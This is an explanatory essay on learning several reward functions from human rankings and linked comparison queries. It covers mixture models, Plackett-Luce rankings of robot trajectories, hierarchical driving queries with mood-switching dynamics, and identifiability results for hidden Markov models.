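Three-way choices helped with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy stayed far below what the researchers achieved when they knew the personality types. For the third personality, a single model was the most accurate of the three methods that worked without this information. A three-way answer can also carry up to 1.58 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a pairwise answer, which may account for part of the gain. The researchers built this test around the case in which pairwise comparisons are known to fail, so it can't show how often such cases arise.

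In a second experiment, EM-DPO was given only pairwise comparisons, but had 32 answers from each of 1,500 simulated users. The users came from four countries and answered according to national opinion polls. EM-DPO predicted choices more accurately than a single model for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurately for Indonesia and Mexico. It did better for all four countries when measured by the margin by which the models scored the chosen answer above the other.

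Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a way to combine the models into one. Their method minimises the largest *regret* of any group, where regret is the expected reward a group loses compared with having its own model. In the poll experiment, the worst-off group's regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single model trained on everybody. In the personality experiment, the improvement was smaller, from 4.14 to 3.44.

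### Learning from rankings of trajectories

Myers and colleagues, who brought rankings to robotics, argue from Zhao and colleagues' results that pairwise comparisons are unsuitable for learning several reward functions, because they fail in some cases. Such cases do exist, but Zhang and colleagues proved a year later that they are exceptional when there are two modes. The better argument for rankings is that they need far fewer answers.

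In their method, a person sees K trajectories and ranks them all. Within mode m, the Plackett-Luce model gives the ranking A₁, A₂, …, A_K, from best to worst, the probability

P(A₁, …, A_K | m) = ∏ᵢ exp(R_m(Aᵢ)) / [exp(R_m(Aᵢ)) + … + exp(R_m(A_K))]

where the product runs over the positions i from 1 to K. With M modes and shares s₁ to s_M, the probability of the ranking is

P(A₁, …, A_K) = s₁ P(A₁, …, A_K | 1) + … + s_M P(A₁, …, A_K | M)

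The program multiplies the probabilities of the choices in a ranking within each mode before averaging over the modes. This assumes that the person stays in one mode for the whole ranking. Under that assumption, a ranking of six trajectories amounts to five choices known to come from the same mode, whereas five separate comparisons may come from different modes.

The first person in the three-item example shows how much this helps. She gives the ranking a, b, c with probability 0.950 × 0.953 ≈ 0.905 in her first mode and almost never in her second. Across both modes, a, b, c and c, b, a each have a probability of about 0.45, and the other four rankings have a combined probability of about 0.1, whereas an indifferent person gives each of the six rankings with a probability of about 0.17.

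The program estimates the weights and shares by Bayesian updating. It starts with a standard normal distribution for each weight and treats all combinations of shares as equally likely. After receiving answers, it represents the updated distribution with 100 samples of the parameters. Each sample comes from a separate random search, because a single long search tended to stay near one plausible solution and miss others.

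To decide how many trajectories to show, Myers and colleagues take over the third theorem of Zhao and colleagues. That theorem concerns people who rank every item there is, whereas a robot has hundreds of trajectories and shows a few at a time. They prove that the same condition is enough if the program can ask about every set of K trajectories:

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

This gives K = 6 for two modes, the number used in all the experiments, and K = 8 for three. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it has the same exceptions as the original theorem. These exceptions are a negligible part of all possible rewards for six items. But if there are only three features, the weighted sums of those features are also a negligible part, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

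### Simulations with one, two and five modes

Myers and colleagues used two tasks. For LunarLander, a simple computer game about landing a spacecraft, they prepared 1,000 trajectories described by eight features. For the banana task, they recorded 351 movements of a real Fetch robot, which varied in the shelf, the speed, the grip on the banana and its final position.

The first experiment compared a model with one reward function to a model with two. It simulated 100 pairs of people with random weights and shares. Each pair answered 15 randomly chosen questions by ranking six trajectories in each. With more answers, the error of the two-reward model fell, while the median error of the one-reward model stayed roughly constant and its average error rose erratically.

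The measure partly guarantees this result. It adds up the squared distances between the estimated weights and each person's true weights, and one set of weights can't match two different people. The lowest error a single set can achieve is at the midpoint between them, and with eight features that error averages 8 under the distribution the researchers used. The experiment shows that the two-mode model can learn from 15 rankings, but it isn't a fair measure of how much worse a single reward function predicts choices.

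A further simulation is more informative on that point, because it measured how well each model predicted new rankings. The true number of modes was five, and the models were fitted with one, three, five or seven. Only the model with one mode did significantly worse than the others, and seven did about as well as five, so assuming too many modes seems safer than assuming one. This simulation used rankings of six trajectories and only three features, so the theory did not guarantee that five modes, or even two, were identifiable. The method still worked well, at least for simulated people who followed the assumed model exactly.

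### Choosing which trajectories to rank

The other simulations tested whether the program should pick its questions. Using 75 simulated pairs of people, Myers and colleagues compared two rules for choosing questions, information gain and volume removal, with asking random ones. In LunarLander, information gain reached the same predictive accuracy with about 35% fewer answers than random questions and about 60% fewer than volume removal. In the banana task, it needed about 25% fewer answers than either. Information gain also reduced errors in the estimated weights significantly faster in LunarLander, but not in the banana task, which had fewer and simpler trajectories.

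They also trained a LunarLander controller on each of the 150 learned reward functions and scored each controller with the corresponding true reward function. The controllers scored higher when the program had chosen its questions by information gain, although the scores varied widely because some reward functions allow much higher scores than others.

### The user studies

The researchers then ran two online studies. In one, 24 people ranked LunarLander trajectories, and in the other, 26 people ranked videos of the Fetch robot. In both, the program used 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 random ones, and the researchers tested its predictions on 10 more random questions.

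In the LunarLander study, each question came with an instruction either to land softly on the pad or to stay in the air as long as possible. One instruction had probability 0.6 and the other 0.4. The program received the person's rankings but not the instructions. When it chose questions by information gain, it needed 9 or 10 to predict as well as it did after 15 random ones, about 35% fewer.

In the robot study, people took part in pairs. They read descriptions of the three shelves, and the researchers told them there was no correct choice. For each question, the program picked one of the two people at random, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and did not record which. Both ways of choosing questions reached similar final accuracy. Choosing questions by information gain was significantly better over the whole course of learning, but it needed only about 10% fewer answers to reach the final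 accuracy.

These studies show that the method can learn from real people's error-prone rankings, but not that one person has several reward functions. The researchers created the modes themselves, by changing the instruction in the first study and by mixing two people's answers in the second. Both studies mainly compared two ways of choosing questions, using the same two-mode model for each. The researchers also drew the mode at random for each question, as a mixture with fixed shares assumes, so the mode did not depend on what had just happened.

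### The cost of ranking

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the number of modes to be set in advance. They suggest fitting the model with several different numbers of modes and comparing the results. The simulation with five modes suggests that a moderate overestimate does little harm to predictions. But a model with too many modes may still split one real mode in two, which matters if someone wants to interpret the modes or choose between them.

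Ranking also takes effort, since forty questions with six videos each give a person 240 videos to rank, to learn about only two modes. A guarantee for three modes would require eight videos in each question. A person can build a ranking by repeatedly picking the best remaining video or by comparing two at a time, but the second method can take ten comparisons for six videos.

Those ten comparisons are as informative as a ranking if and only if the person stays in the same mode while making them. Zhang and colleagues note that several earlier methods rely on groups of comparisons known to come from one mode. Basu and colleagues use only pairs but allow the mode to change from one comparison to the next.

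## How does a hierarchical comparison query work?

A *hierarchical query* is a sequence of comparisons in which each one continues from the trajectory the person has just chosen. Basu and colleagues designed it for people whose preferences change in response to what other drivers do. The query includes the event that may change the person's mood, and the next comparison starts where that event ends. Ordinary comparison questions instead jump from one scene to another.

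### The cut-in example

*Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) gives the fullest version of the example that motivates the method. A white car tries to merge in front of a person's autonomous car, and the person wants their car to slow down and make room. The white car cuts in close and then drives slowly, so the person gets frustrated and wants to speed up and overtake it. Basu calls the first mode cooperative and the second competitive.

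A hierarchical query turns such a story into a series of steps called *sub-queries*:

- q0 is an opening demonstration. The person watches one clip, such as a white car cutting in, and doesn't answer anything.
- q1 offers two continuations of that clip. In one the person's car might yield to the next car that tries to merge, and in the other it might hold its place.
- q2 offers two continuations of whichever trajectory the person chose in q1.

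The person watches five clips and gives two answers. The second pair of clips depends on the first answer, so the program needs a pair ready for each possible choice, which makes seven clips in all. The sequence could be longer, but the researchers implemented only two comparisons.

The opening demonstration is meant to reset the person's mood. Basu and colleagues assume that a person's next mode depends only on current experience, so a new clip should clear any irritation from the previous query. Without this assumption, the program would have to treat the whole session as one sequence.

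### Reward dynamics

Because a trajectory includes the actions of the surrounding cars, its features can reflect what other drivers did. Each mode j has its own reward weights, w_j, as in a mixture. What is new is a second set of weights for each mode, β_j, which defines a *mode-utility function*:

U_j(A) = β_j · φ(A)

Here A is the trajectory the person has just chosen, or the opening clip if they have not chosen one yet. The higher U_j(A) is compared with the other modes' values, the more likely the person is to be in mode j next.

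Basu and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a calm driver who gets cut off. She thinks afterward that a more aggressive driver would have left a smaller gap and kept the other car out. She may then become aggressive or stay calm, so the model gives each mode a probability.

The formula does not reproduce that reasoning, because it doesn't calculate how the scene would have gone if she had been aggressive, and β_j need not be related to w_j. A program could therefore learn that a person becomes competitive in situations where competitive driving doesn't benefit her. That may be an advantage, since angry drivers do not always act in their own interest.

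A person's *reward dynamics* are their reward weights and mode-utility weights together, written (w, β). The program learns both from the person's answers. Basu uses γ instead of β in her dissertation, and Bıyık uses θ in his.

### The probability of switching

The designer also supplies a table G with a row for each current mode and a column for each next mode. Each entry is the probability of that switch when the last trajectory favours no mode over any other, and each row adds up to 1. G represents how easily people in general move between modes. For example, a defensive driver is more likely to become neutral than offensive. The program takes G as fixed and does not learn it.

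After trajectory A, the probability that a person in mode j moves to mode j′ is

P(j → j′ | A) = G(j, j′) exp(U_j′(A)) / Σ_m G(j, m) exp(U_m(A))

where the sum runs over all the modes m, including the current one. If every mode has the same utility, the exponentials cancel and the probability is just G(j, j′).

With two modes, only the difference between their mode-utility weights matters. These differences are the *gate weights*, g = β₁ − β₂. The odds of mode 1 against mode 2 in the next sub-query are

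[G(j, 1) / G(j, 2)] × exp(g · φ(A))

Learning g instead of β₁ and β₂ reduces the number of weights to estimate, from 20 to 15 when there are five features. The program must still learn each mode's reward weights separately, because the person's choices in a mode depend on that mode's weights, not on how they differ from the other mode's.

To illustrate the effect of G, suppose mode 1 is competitive, mode 2 is cooperative, and the last trajectory gives g · φ(A) = 2.

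A *uniform* G gives every switch the same probability, which is 1/2 with two modes. The probability that the person is competitive next is then 0.88 (odds of e² ≈ 7.4 to 1), whichever mode they were in before. Basu and colleagues recommend a uniform G for modes that have no natural order.

A designer who thinks moods tend to last could instead give each mode a 90% chance of continuing. After the same trajectory, a person who started out competitive would still be competitive with probability 0.985, while a person who started out cooperative would become competitive with probability only 0.45.

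The *identity matrix* is the extreme case, with a 1 for staying in each mode and a 0 for every switch, so no trajectory can change the person's mode. Each hierarchical query then yields a group of answers from a single mode, which is the kind of data that several earlier methods for learning mixtures require.

A *band matrix* has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal and close to it. It suits modes that form a scale, such as defensive, neutral and offensive, where a person can move only between neighbouring modes in one step. A defensive person must therefore become neutral before becoming offensive, even if a trajectory strongly favours the offensive mode.

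Because the formula multiplies by G, a zero in the table is permanent. If the designer rules out a switch that the person does make, no number of answers will correct the mistake.

### The starting mode

The program also needs a probability for each mode during the opening demonstration. People will rarely be in a mode that G makes hard to enter, so Basu and colleagues use the *stationary distribution* of G, the proportions that another step of switching would leave unchanged, instead of treating all modes as equally likely. Suppose G gives a cooperative person a 10% chance of becoming competitive and a competitive person a 50% chance of becoming cooperative. The stationary proportions are five sixths cooperative and one sixth competitive, because 10% of five sixths equals 50% of one sixth.

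The identity matrix leaves any proportions unchanged, so in that case the designer has to choose the starting distribution. Basu suggests equal probabilities as one option.

The starting distribution depends only on G, so two people with the same G but very different mode-utility weights start each query with the same probabilities, even if one of them is usually in a competitive mood when she drives. The opening demonstration partly makes up for this, because the switch that follows it depends on the person's own weights.

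### The probability of a set of answers

To update its estimates, the program has to calculate how likely a person's answers are under each candidate (w, β). It does not observe the modes, so it considers every path that the person could have taken through them. For each path it multiplies the probability of the starting mode, the probability of each switch and the probability of each answer in the mode that applied at the time. It then adds up the results:

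P(a₁, …, a_s) = Σ P(j₀) ∏ᵢ P(jᵢ₋₁ → jᵢ | Aᵢ₋₁) P(aᵢ | jᵢ)

Here s is the number of comparisons, aᵢ is the answer to sub-query i, and jᵢ is the mode during that sub-query. A₀ is the opening clip, and each later Aᵢ is the trajectory the person chose in sub-query i. The product runs over i from 1 to s, and the sum runs over all paths j₀, j₁, …, j_s. This is a kind of hidden Markov model, in which a sequence of unobserved states produces the data, but here the person's choices also affect the next state.

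With k modes there are k^(s+1) paths, so two modes and two comparisons give eight. Basu and colleagues reduced the number by restricting G. They first required that all the switches a row allows have equal entries, so that the designer decides only which switches are possible. They then set k = 2, s = 2 and every entry of G to 1/2. The chance of each mode now depends on the last trajectory and not on the mode before it. The starting mode therefore drops out, which leaves four paths:

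P(a₁, a₂) = Σ P(j₁ | A₀) P(a₁ | j₁) P(j₂ | A₁) P(a₂ | j₂)

The sum is over both values of j₁ and both values of j₂. The probability of mode 1 after trajectory A is 1 / (1 + exp(−g · φ(A))), and mode 2 has the remaining probability.

This is the only version that the researchers implemented, and in it a person's next mood does not depend directly on their current one. If two people with the same weights choose the same trajectory, one angry and the other calm, the model gives them the same chance of being competitive in the next sub-query.

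### A worked example

A made-up example with two features illustrates the calculation. The first feature, context, is +1 if another car cuts the driver off during the trajectory and −1 if another car lets her through. The second is 1 if her car holds its place and 0 if it yields.

The gate weight on context is 2, so being cut off makes the competitive mode more likely. Her reward weight on holding her place is +3 in the competitive mode and −3 in the cooperative mode. The other weights are zero.

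After being cut off, she is competitive with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.881. When competitive, she chooses to hold her place with probability 0.953, and when cooperative, with probability 0.047. Her overall chance of holding after being cut off is

0.881 × 0.953 + 0.119 × 0.047 ≈ 0.845

After being let through, the chances of the two modes are reversed and she holds with probability 0.155.

Now suppose the opening clip shows a white car cutting her off. In q1, if she yields, a second car cuts her off too, and if she holds, that car's driver gives way. In q2 she faces the same kind of choice. The table shows how the program would calculate the probability that she yields and then holds, a sequence in which both cars cut her off.

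| Mode in q1 | Mode in q2 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Competitive | 0.881 × 0.047 × 0.881 × 0.953 | 0.0350 |
| Competitive | Cooperative | 0.881 × 0.047 × 0.119 × 0.047 | 0.0002 |
| Cooperative | Competitive | 0.119 × 0.953 × 0.881 × 0.953 | 0.0953 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 0.119 × 0.953 × 0.119 × 0.047 | 0.0006 |

The total is 0.131, which is also 0.155 × 0.845. About 73% of it comes from the path where she was cooperative and then became competitive, as in Basu's story. Most of the rest comes from the path where she was competitive all along and yielded by mistake. Even a program that had learned her weights exactly could not be sure that her mood had changed between the two answers.

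For the same query, "hold, then hold" also has a probability of 0.131, and "yield, then yield" has 0.024. The most likely pair of answers is "hold, then yield", at 0.714. The first cut-in makes her competitive, so she blocks the second car. That car's driver gives way, which makes her cooperative, so she lets the next car in. Her first choice affects her second by determining what happens to her in between.

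### Learning from the answers

Learning works as it does for a single reward function, except that each candidate is a complete set of reward dynamics and the program updates after each pair of answers.

Suppose there are only three candidates, each with a competitive mode and a cooperative mode that have the reward weights above. They differ in what makes the person competitive. This time the opening clip shows another car letting her through. She yields in q1, the next car cuts her off, and she holds her place in q2.

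| Candidate | Probability before | Chance of these answers | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive after being cut off | 0.333 | 0.714 | 0.722 |
| Equally likely to be in either mode, whatever happens | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.253 |
| Competitive after being let through | 0.333 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

One query has more than doubled the probability of the first candidate and nearly ruled out the third. The earlier query would have been less useful if she had yielded and then held, because those answers have a probability of 0.131 under both the first and third candidates, so the program could not have told the two apart. How much the program learns depends heavily on which clips it shows, and Basu and colleagues choose the clips by volume removal.

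The actual program starts from a uniform distribution over a continuous range of weights. That range has to be bounded, so the researchers limit the size of each mode's weights. Bıyık limits both the reward weights and the mode-utility weights to a length of 1. Under that limit, if two trajectories differ by one unit in a single feature, the person picks the better one at most 73% of the time. To represent somebody more decisive, such as the driver in the example, designers have to scale up the features or multiply the rewards by a rationality coefficient. Bıyık's choice formula includes such a coefficient, but his formula for switching does not.

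### Label switching

The names "mode 1" and "mode 2" are arbitrary. The driver in the example has reward weights of +3 in mode 1 and −3 in mode 2, with a gate weight of 2. Swapping the names gives reward weights of −3 in mode 1 and +3 in mode 2, with a gate weight of −2. Both versions give the same probability to every possible set of answers, so no data can distinguish them. Statisticians call this problem *label switching*.

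The program can fail to learn anything useful if half of its candidates use one set of names and half use the other. Their average weights are then all zero, which describes a person who doesn't care whether the car holds or yields and whose mood never depends on events.

To prevent this, Basu and colleagues fix the order of the modes. Mode 1 must have the largest mode-utility weight on the first feature, mode 2 the next largest, and so on. With two modes, this means the first gate weight must be positive. In the example, the first feature is context, so the program keeps the version with a gate weight of 2 and discards the one with −2.

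The rule works well only if the first feature has a clear effect on the person's mode. Suppose the designers had put closeness to the lane centre first, and the driver's gate weight on it was 0.01. The rule would exclude the exact swap, in which that weight is −0.01. But it would allow a near-copy of the swap that keeps the weight at +0.01 and swaps everything else, and this near-copy gives almost the same probabilities as the truth. Something like this may have happened in the researchers' simulations. Basu reports that they could not fully prevent label switching, and she attributes the slow learning of the gate weights to it.

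Swapping the modes' names is undetectable only when G treats the modes alike, as a uniform G does. If the designer has already made mode 1 the rare one, also ordering the modes by β could force the program to attach the rare mode's prior to the wrong reward function.

### More than two options

In his dissertation, Bıyık extends the method to sub-queries with any number of options. The person picks a favourite from several continuations, and the next sub-query continues from that one. The logit model again describes the choice, and the rest of the likelihood stays the same. He also allows rewards and mode-utilities that are not weighted sums.

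If each of the two comparisons offered three options instead of two, there would be nine possible sets of answers instead of four. The extra options might also help distinguish modes with opposite weights, for which pairwise answers are least informative. But the person would have to watch seven clips instead of five, and Bıyık's experiments use pairs.

### What the model assumes

The implemented model relies on five main assumptions:

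- The designers know which features matter.
- The reward in each mode is a weighted sum of those features.
- The designers know how many modes the person has.
- The person stays in one mode for the whole of a sub-query.
- The opening demonstration resets the person's mood.

The first assumption is harder to satisfy here than in ordinary reward learning, because the same features have to explain both what the person prefers and what changes her mood. None of the features that Basu and colleagues give as examples, such as speed and distance to the nearest car, directly shows whether another car has cut in. A car just ahead may have cut in, or the person's own car may have been following it closely for some time. If the two trajectories have the same feature values, the model predicts the same mood after each. The worked example avoids this problem only because it has a feature for being cut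 off.

The weighted sum that governs switching also has no constant term, so in the worked example the chance of being competitive after being let through (0.119) must equal one minus the chance of it after being cut off (0.881). The model therefore cannot represent a driver who is competitive half the time after being cut off and almost never otherwise. Designers could fix this by adding a feature that always equals 1 or by choosing a G that favours the cooperative mode. The implemented G is uniform.

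Assuming one mode per sub-query is awkward when the annoying event happens in the middle of a clip. In the model, the person judges the whole clip in the mood she was in before it started, and the event affects her only in the next sub-query. The model also ignores any effect of the rejected trajectory on her mood, although she watched that clip too. If her car nearly crashed in the rejected clip, she may not answer the next question calmly.

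A short clip could plausibly reset a brief irritation, but less plausibly the impatience of being stuck behind a slow car, which is one of the situations Basu and colleagues use to motivate the method. Impatience builds up, but in the implemented version only the most recent trajectory affects the next mode. Ten seconds and ten minutes behind the same car have the same effect if the last clip is the same. A G that makes moods last would give the model some memory within a query, though the next opening demonstration would probably still clear most of it.

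The researchers disagree somewhat about whether modelling the transitions between modes makes the modes easier to identify. Later proofs have shown that their starting view, that pairwise comparisons can reveal only a static reward function, was too pessimistic. Basu writes that modelling the transitions solves the problem, but she offers no proof and acknowledges that there is no guarantee for larger numbers of modes. Bıyık is more cautious and points out that the problem is not necessarily easier, because the program must also learn the transitions.

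## What does linking the questions add?

The short derivations below settle part of this disagreement. They are not in the paper by Basu and colleagues, but they start from its equation 9, which gives the probability of two answers when there are two modes and G is uniform.

A uniform G makes the next mode independent of the current one, given the trajectory just chosen, so the sum over both modes splits into a product of two smaller sums:

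P(a₁, a₂) = [Σ P(j₁ | A₀) P(a₁ | j₁)] × [Σ P(j₂ | A₁) P(a₂ | j₂)]

The left-hand sum runs over j₁ and the right-hand one over j₂. Each is the probability of one answer to one comparison that follows one clip. The program could get the same two factors from separate questions, by showing A₀ and asking the first comparison, then on another day showing A₁ as a new opening clip and asking the second. In the worked example, the probability of "hold, then yield" was 0.714, which is 0.845 × 0.845. The probability factors this way for any number of modes and comparisons, as long as all the rows of G are identical.

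Bıyık says the links between modes let the program estimate the next mode from the current feedback. In the implemented version, the current answer helps with this only by determining which trajectory comes next.

Under this model, linking also limits which questions can be used, because the clip before the second comparison must be one the person chose. If she yields in 85% of queries, the program gets little data on what she does after holding her place. Separate questions could show her either situation as often as needed. Linking does save viewing time, because the chosen clip also serves as the next opening clip. Two comparisons take five clips instead of six, and ten would take 21 instead of 30.

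### What the preceding clip adds

Anything the implemented model gains over ordinary comparisons must therefore come from the clip shown before each comparison, its *context*. That gain can be large. Take two modes with opposite weights, w and −w, which pairwise comparisons can't reveal when the modes are equally common. Let c be the context and Δ the features of trajectory A minus those of trajectory B. The probability that the person picks A is then

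P(A) = ½ + ½ · tanh(g · φ(c) / 2) · tanh(w · Δ / 2)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 through the origin. The factor with g is the probability of mode 1 after this context minus the probability of mode 2. The factor with w is the probability that a person in mode 1 picks A minus the probability that she picks B.

If the context favours neither mode, the factor with g is zero and the person chooses each option in a pair half the time, whatever w is. In any other context, the choices reveal the preferences. For the driver in the cut-in example, the factor with g is 0.762 and the other factor is 0.905 after another car cuts her off, so she holds her place 84.5% of the time. After a car lets her through, the factor with g becomes −0.762 and she holds her place 15.5% of the time.

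The program can also calculate the sizes of the weights. Suppose the feature for holding her place is graded, so that one trajectory can be one or two units firmer than the other. After being cut off, she picks the firmer one 84.5% of the time when the difference is one unit and 87.9% when it is two. If her modes are opposites, only a reward weight of size 3 and a gate weight of size 2 produce both figures. The weights can be both positive or both negative, but the two cases describe the same driver with the names of the modes swapped.

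A single context cannot show that her modes are opposites. After being cut off, a second driver might want to hold her place in 76% of cases and be indifferent in the rest. She would answer every pair shown after that clip with the same probabilities as the first driver. Their answers would differ after a clip in which another car lets them through. The first driver then picks the yielding trajectory 84.5% of the time, while the second picks it at most half the time because neither of her modes favours yielding. The program therefore needs contexts that shift the modes by different amounts, and features that record the difference.

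It also requires the driver's mood to depend on what the clips show. If she is competitive because she slept badly, her gate weights are zero and no choice of context will help.

Basu is therefore right that modelling the transitions can reveal modes that ordinary pairs can't. But in the version she and her colleagues implemented, the dependence on context reveals these modes, and one comparison after one clip is enough.

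### What lasting moods would add

Linking matters more if a mood carries over from one comparison to the next. The extreme case is an identity matrix for G, under which the mode never changes within a query. Suppose the driver is equally likely to start in either mode and the program asks her to choose between holding and yielding twice, with the same two options each time. In one mode she holds with probability 0.953, and in the other with probability 0.047. The probability of "hold, hold" is

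½ × (0.953² + 0.047²) ≈ 0.455

and the probability of "hold, yield" is 0.953 × 0.047 ≈ 0.045. The other two pairs of answers mirror these. An indifferent person would give each of the four with probability 0.25.

Each answer on its own still splits evenly, so all the information is in whether the two answers match. If the answers matched in nine of ten such queries, that result would be about 39 times as likely under the two opposite modes as under indifference. The program doesn't need an informative context to tell the two cases apart.

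Real moods presumably last for a while and then change. If the clips favour neither mode, and p is the probability that the mode stays the same from one comparison to the next, the probability of matching answers is ½ + ½ · (2p − 1) · tanh²(w · Δ / 2). For this driver it takes the following values:

| Chance that the mood lasts | Chance that the two answers match |
|---|---|
| 50% (uniform G) | 50% |
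| 70% | 66% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 100% (identity matrix) | 91% |

Under the uniform G, repeating the question in this way reveals nothing about whether she has two opposite modes or none.

Matching answers can also distinguish the three drivers described earlier, who all pick the faster of two trajectories 69% of the time when the speeds differ by one unit. The table assumes that any mood lasts for two questions and that random clicks are independent.

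| Driver | Picks the faster one | Gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of +4 on speed in 70% of moods, −4 in 30% | 69% | 96% |
| Weight of +4 in 40% of moods, indifferent in 60% | 69% | 69% |
| Always +4, but clicks at random 60% of the time | 69% | 57% |

In practice, people may repeat an answer for other reasons, such as remembering what they just said. Marketing researchers face the same problem with shoppers who keep buying one brand. Netzer, Ebbes and Bijmolt (2016), in *Hidden Markov Models in Marketing*, distinguish two explanations. The last purchase may change how much a customer likes the brand, which economists call *state dependence*. Or the customer may have a lasting hidden preference that her purchases reflect imperfectly, for example because she occasionally buys another brand for a visitor.

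In their example, a customer who prefers brand A buys it 80% of the time and has a 70% chance of still preferring it at the next purchase. A customer who prefers brand B buys it 90% of the time and has an 80% chance of still preferring it at the next purchase. It follows that the customer buys A 38% of the time overall, but 53% of the time right after buying A.

State dependence could produce the same two figures. A third purchase helps separate the explanations. With hidden preferences, the customer buys A 33% of the time after buying A and then B, but only 27% of the time after buying B twice, because the earlier purchase of A is still evidence about what she prefers. If only the last purchase mattered, the two percentages would be equal. A hierarchical query with two comparisons is too short for this test.

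Netzer, Lattin and Srinivasan (2008), in *A Hidden Markov Model of Customer Relationship Dynamics*, had already combined lasting states with outside events. They modelled a customer's relationship with a firm as a hidden state, let encounters with the firm change the chances of moving between states, and estimated the model from transaction records. Basu and colleagues' general model, before they simplify it by making G uniform, has a similar structure.

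### How many linked answers are enough?

Two answers from the same mode are too few in general. Two yes-or-no questions have four possible pairs of answers, whose probabilities add up to 1, so the data provide three independent numbers. But a person with two fixed modes has five unknowns: the share of one mode, and the chance of a "yes" to each question in each mode. With three questions, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

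Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, proved that three answers are enough for two fixed modes, apart from exceptions with zero volume. For r modes, they require 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 answers, with log₂ r rounded up, so three or four modes need five answers. Their proof uses a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about when a three-way table of numbers, unlike a two-way table, can be broken down into simple parts in only one way.

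They proved a similar result for hidden Markov models, in which the mode can change between answers. Three consecutive yes-or-no answers are again enough for two modes, and five are enough for three modes. Fewer answers are needed if each question offers more options. With three options per question, three consecutive answers are enough for three modes. That would be an advantage of Bıyık's extension to larger sub-queries.

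Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, replaced the unspecified exceptions with two explicit conditions. If they hold, three consecutive observations determine the whole model up to the names of the modes:

- The answer probabilities in the different modes are linearly independent. With two modes and two options, this only means that the modes answer differently.
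- The table of switching probabilities has *full rank*. With two modes, this means that its two rows differ, so the current mode affects the next one.

A uniform G violates the second condition because its rows are identical. The mode-utility weights can't fix this because they change both rows in the same way. Gassiat and colleagues conclude that dependence between successive observations helps identify the hidden groups, but a uniform G removes the dependence that comes from lasting moods.

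With three modes and only two options, the first condition can't hold either. *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026) uses a theorem by Alexandrovich and colleagues (2016) that weakens this condition, requiring only that no two modes have the same answer probabilities. The theorem keeps the full-rank condition, so it also excludes a uniform G. It requires the switching to be *ergodic*, which means roughly that a person can eventually get from any mode to any other. It also needs a much longer sequence, 36 consecutive answers for three modes. Unlike the five-answer guarantee of Allman and colleagues, this one has no exceptions among models that meet its conditions. All these theorems take the number of modes as given. As *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) points out, adding dummy hidden states always produces a different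 model with the same output.

None of these results applies directly to hierarchical queries. They assume that the chances of switching modes stay the same, whereas in a hierarchical query those chances depend on the last trajectory. They also assume that, within a given mode, a person's earlier answers don't affect her answer probabilities, but the second pair of trajectories depends on her first answer. Allman and colleagues noted in 2009 that no identifiability results were known for hidden Markov models in which observations also depend directly on earlier ones.

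The theorems are too demanding for robotics in one respect, though, because they treat each mode's chance of each answer as a separate unknown. A few feature weights determine a driver's choices in thousands of different pairs. When the features vary freely, two answers given in the same mood can be enough, as they were for the three drivers in the table.

### Would one reward function with context do as well?

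A sceptic could accept that context matters but reject the idea of hidden modes. On this view, the driver has one reward function, which favours holding her place after a car cuts her off and yielding after a car lets her through.

To express this in a single reward function, context must be multiplied by another feature, such as holding her place. If context were added as a separate feature, it would cancel out, because both trajectories in a comparison follow the same clip and their rewards would change by the same amount. With a weight of 1.69 on the product, a single reward function predicts that the driver holds 84.5% of the time after being cut off and 15.5% after being let through, the same figures that the two hidden modes produce. If the car only has to choose between those two options, the simpler model is good enough.

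The models differ when the options are further apart. In the hidden-mode model, the driver can't pick the firmer trajectory more often than she is competitive, which is 88.1% of the time after being cut off. This limits the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, to 2.

| Difference in firmness | Log-odds with hidden modes | Log-odds with one reward function |
|---|---|---|
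| 1 | 1.69 (84.5%) | 1.69 (84.5%) |
| 2 | 1.98 (87.9%) | 3.39 (96.7%) |

In 50 choices between trajectories that differ by two units, the hidden-mode driver would pick the less firm one about six times, and the driver with one reward function would pick it once or twice.

Trade-offs with another feature can also change which trajectory the single reward function predicts the driver will pick more often. Suppose she gives clearance a weight of 2 in both modes, and the program has fitted the single reward function to pairs that differ in one feature at a time. After being cut off, she chooses between two trajectories, and the firmer one is a unit firmer but has a unit less clearance. The single reward function predicts that she picks the firmer one 42% of the time. She actually picks it 64% of the time, because she cares more about holding her place than about clearance when she is competitive.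 The error comes from fitting one reward function to a person who has several, and it persists even when the function includes the right context.

The sceptic could reply that careless answers also limit the log-odds. A driver who has a single, decisive reward function but clicks at random 24% of the time would answer the same way as the hidden-mode driver after both clips. Asking about milder contexts could tell the two drivers apart. If a car cuts in only half as sharply, so that the context feature is 0.5, the hidden-mode driver picks the firmer trajectory at most 73% of the time. The careless driver could still pick it up to 88% of the time, because how often she clicks at random doesn't depend on the traffic.

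A model with hidden modes can also need fewer weights than a single reward function. With five features, two modes need 15 weights, while a single reward function in which every feature of the context can affect every preference needs 30 (five ordinary weights and 25 for the products). Having fewer weights helps only if two modes describe the person well. A designer who knows that cut-ins are the cause can use a single reward function with just one product.

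### What linking might still offer in practice

The factorisation assumes that the driver reacts to a clip in the same way whether or not her own choice led to it, which may not be true of real people. A driver who decides to make room and is then cut off may resent it more than someone who sees the same clip without having made a decision. Basu and colleagues also argue that short, separate clips miss the nuances of how cars interact, and a continuous scene shows the person how the situation arose. If linked questions evoke moods that separate ones don't, they could produce better data, even though the implemented formula doesn't account for this effect.

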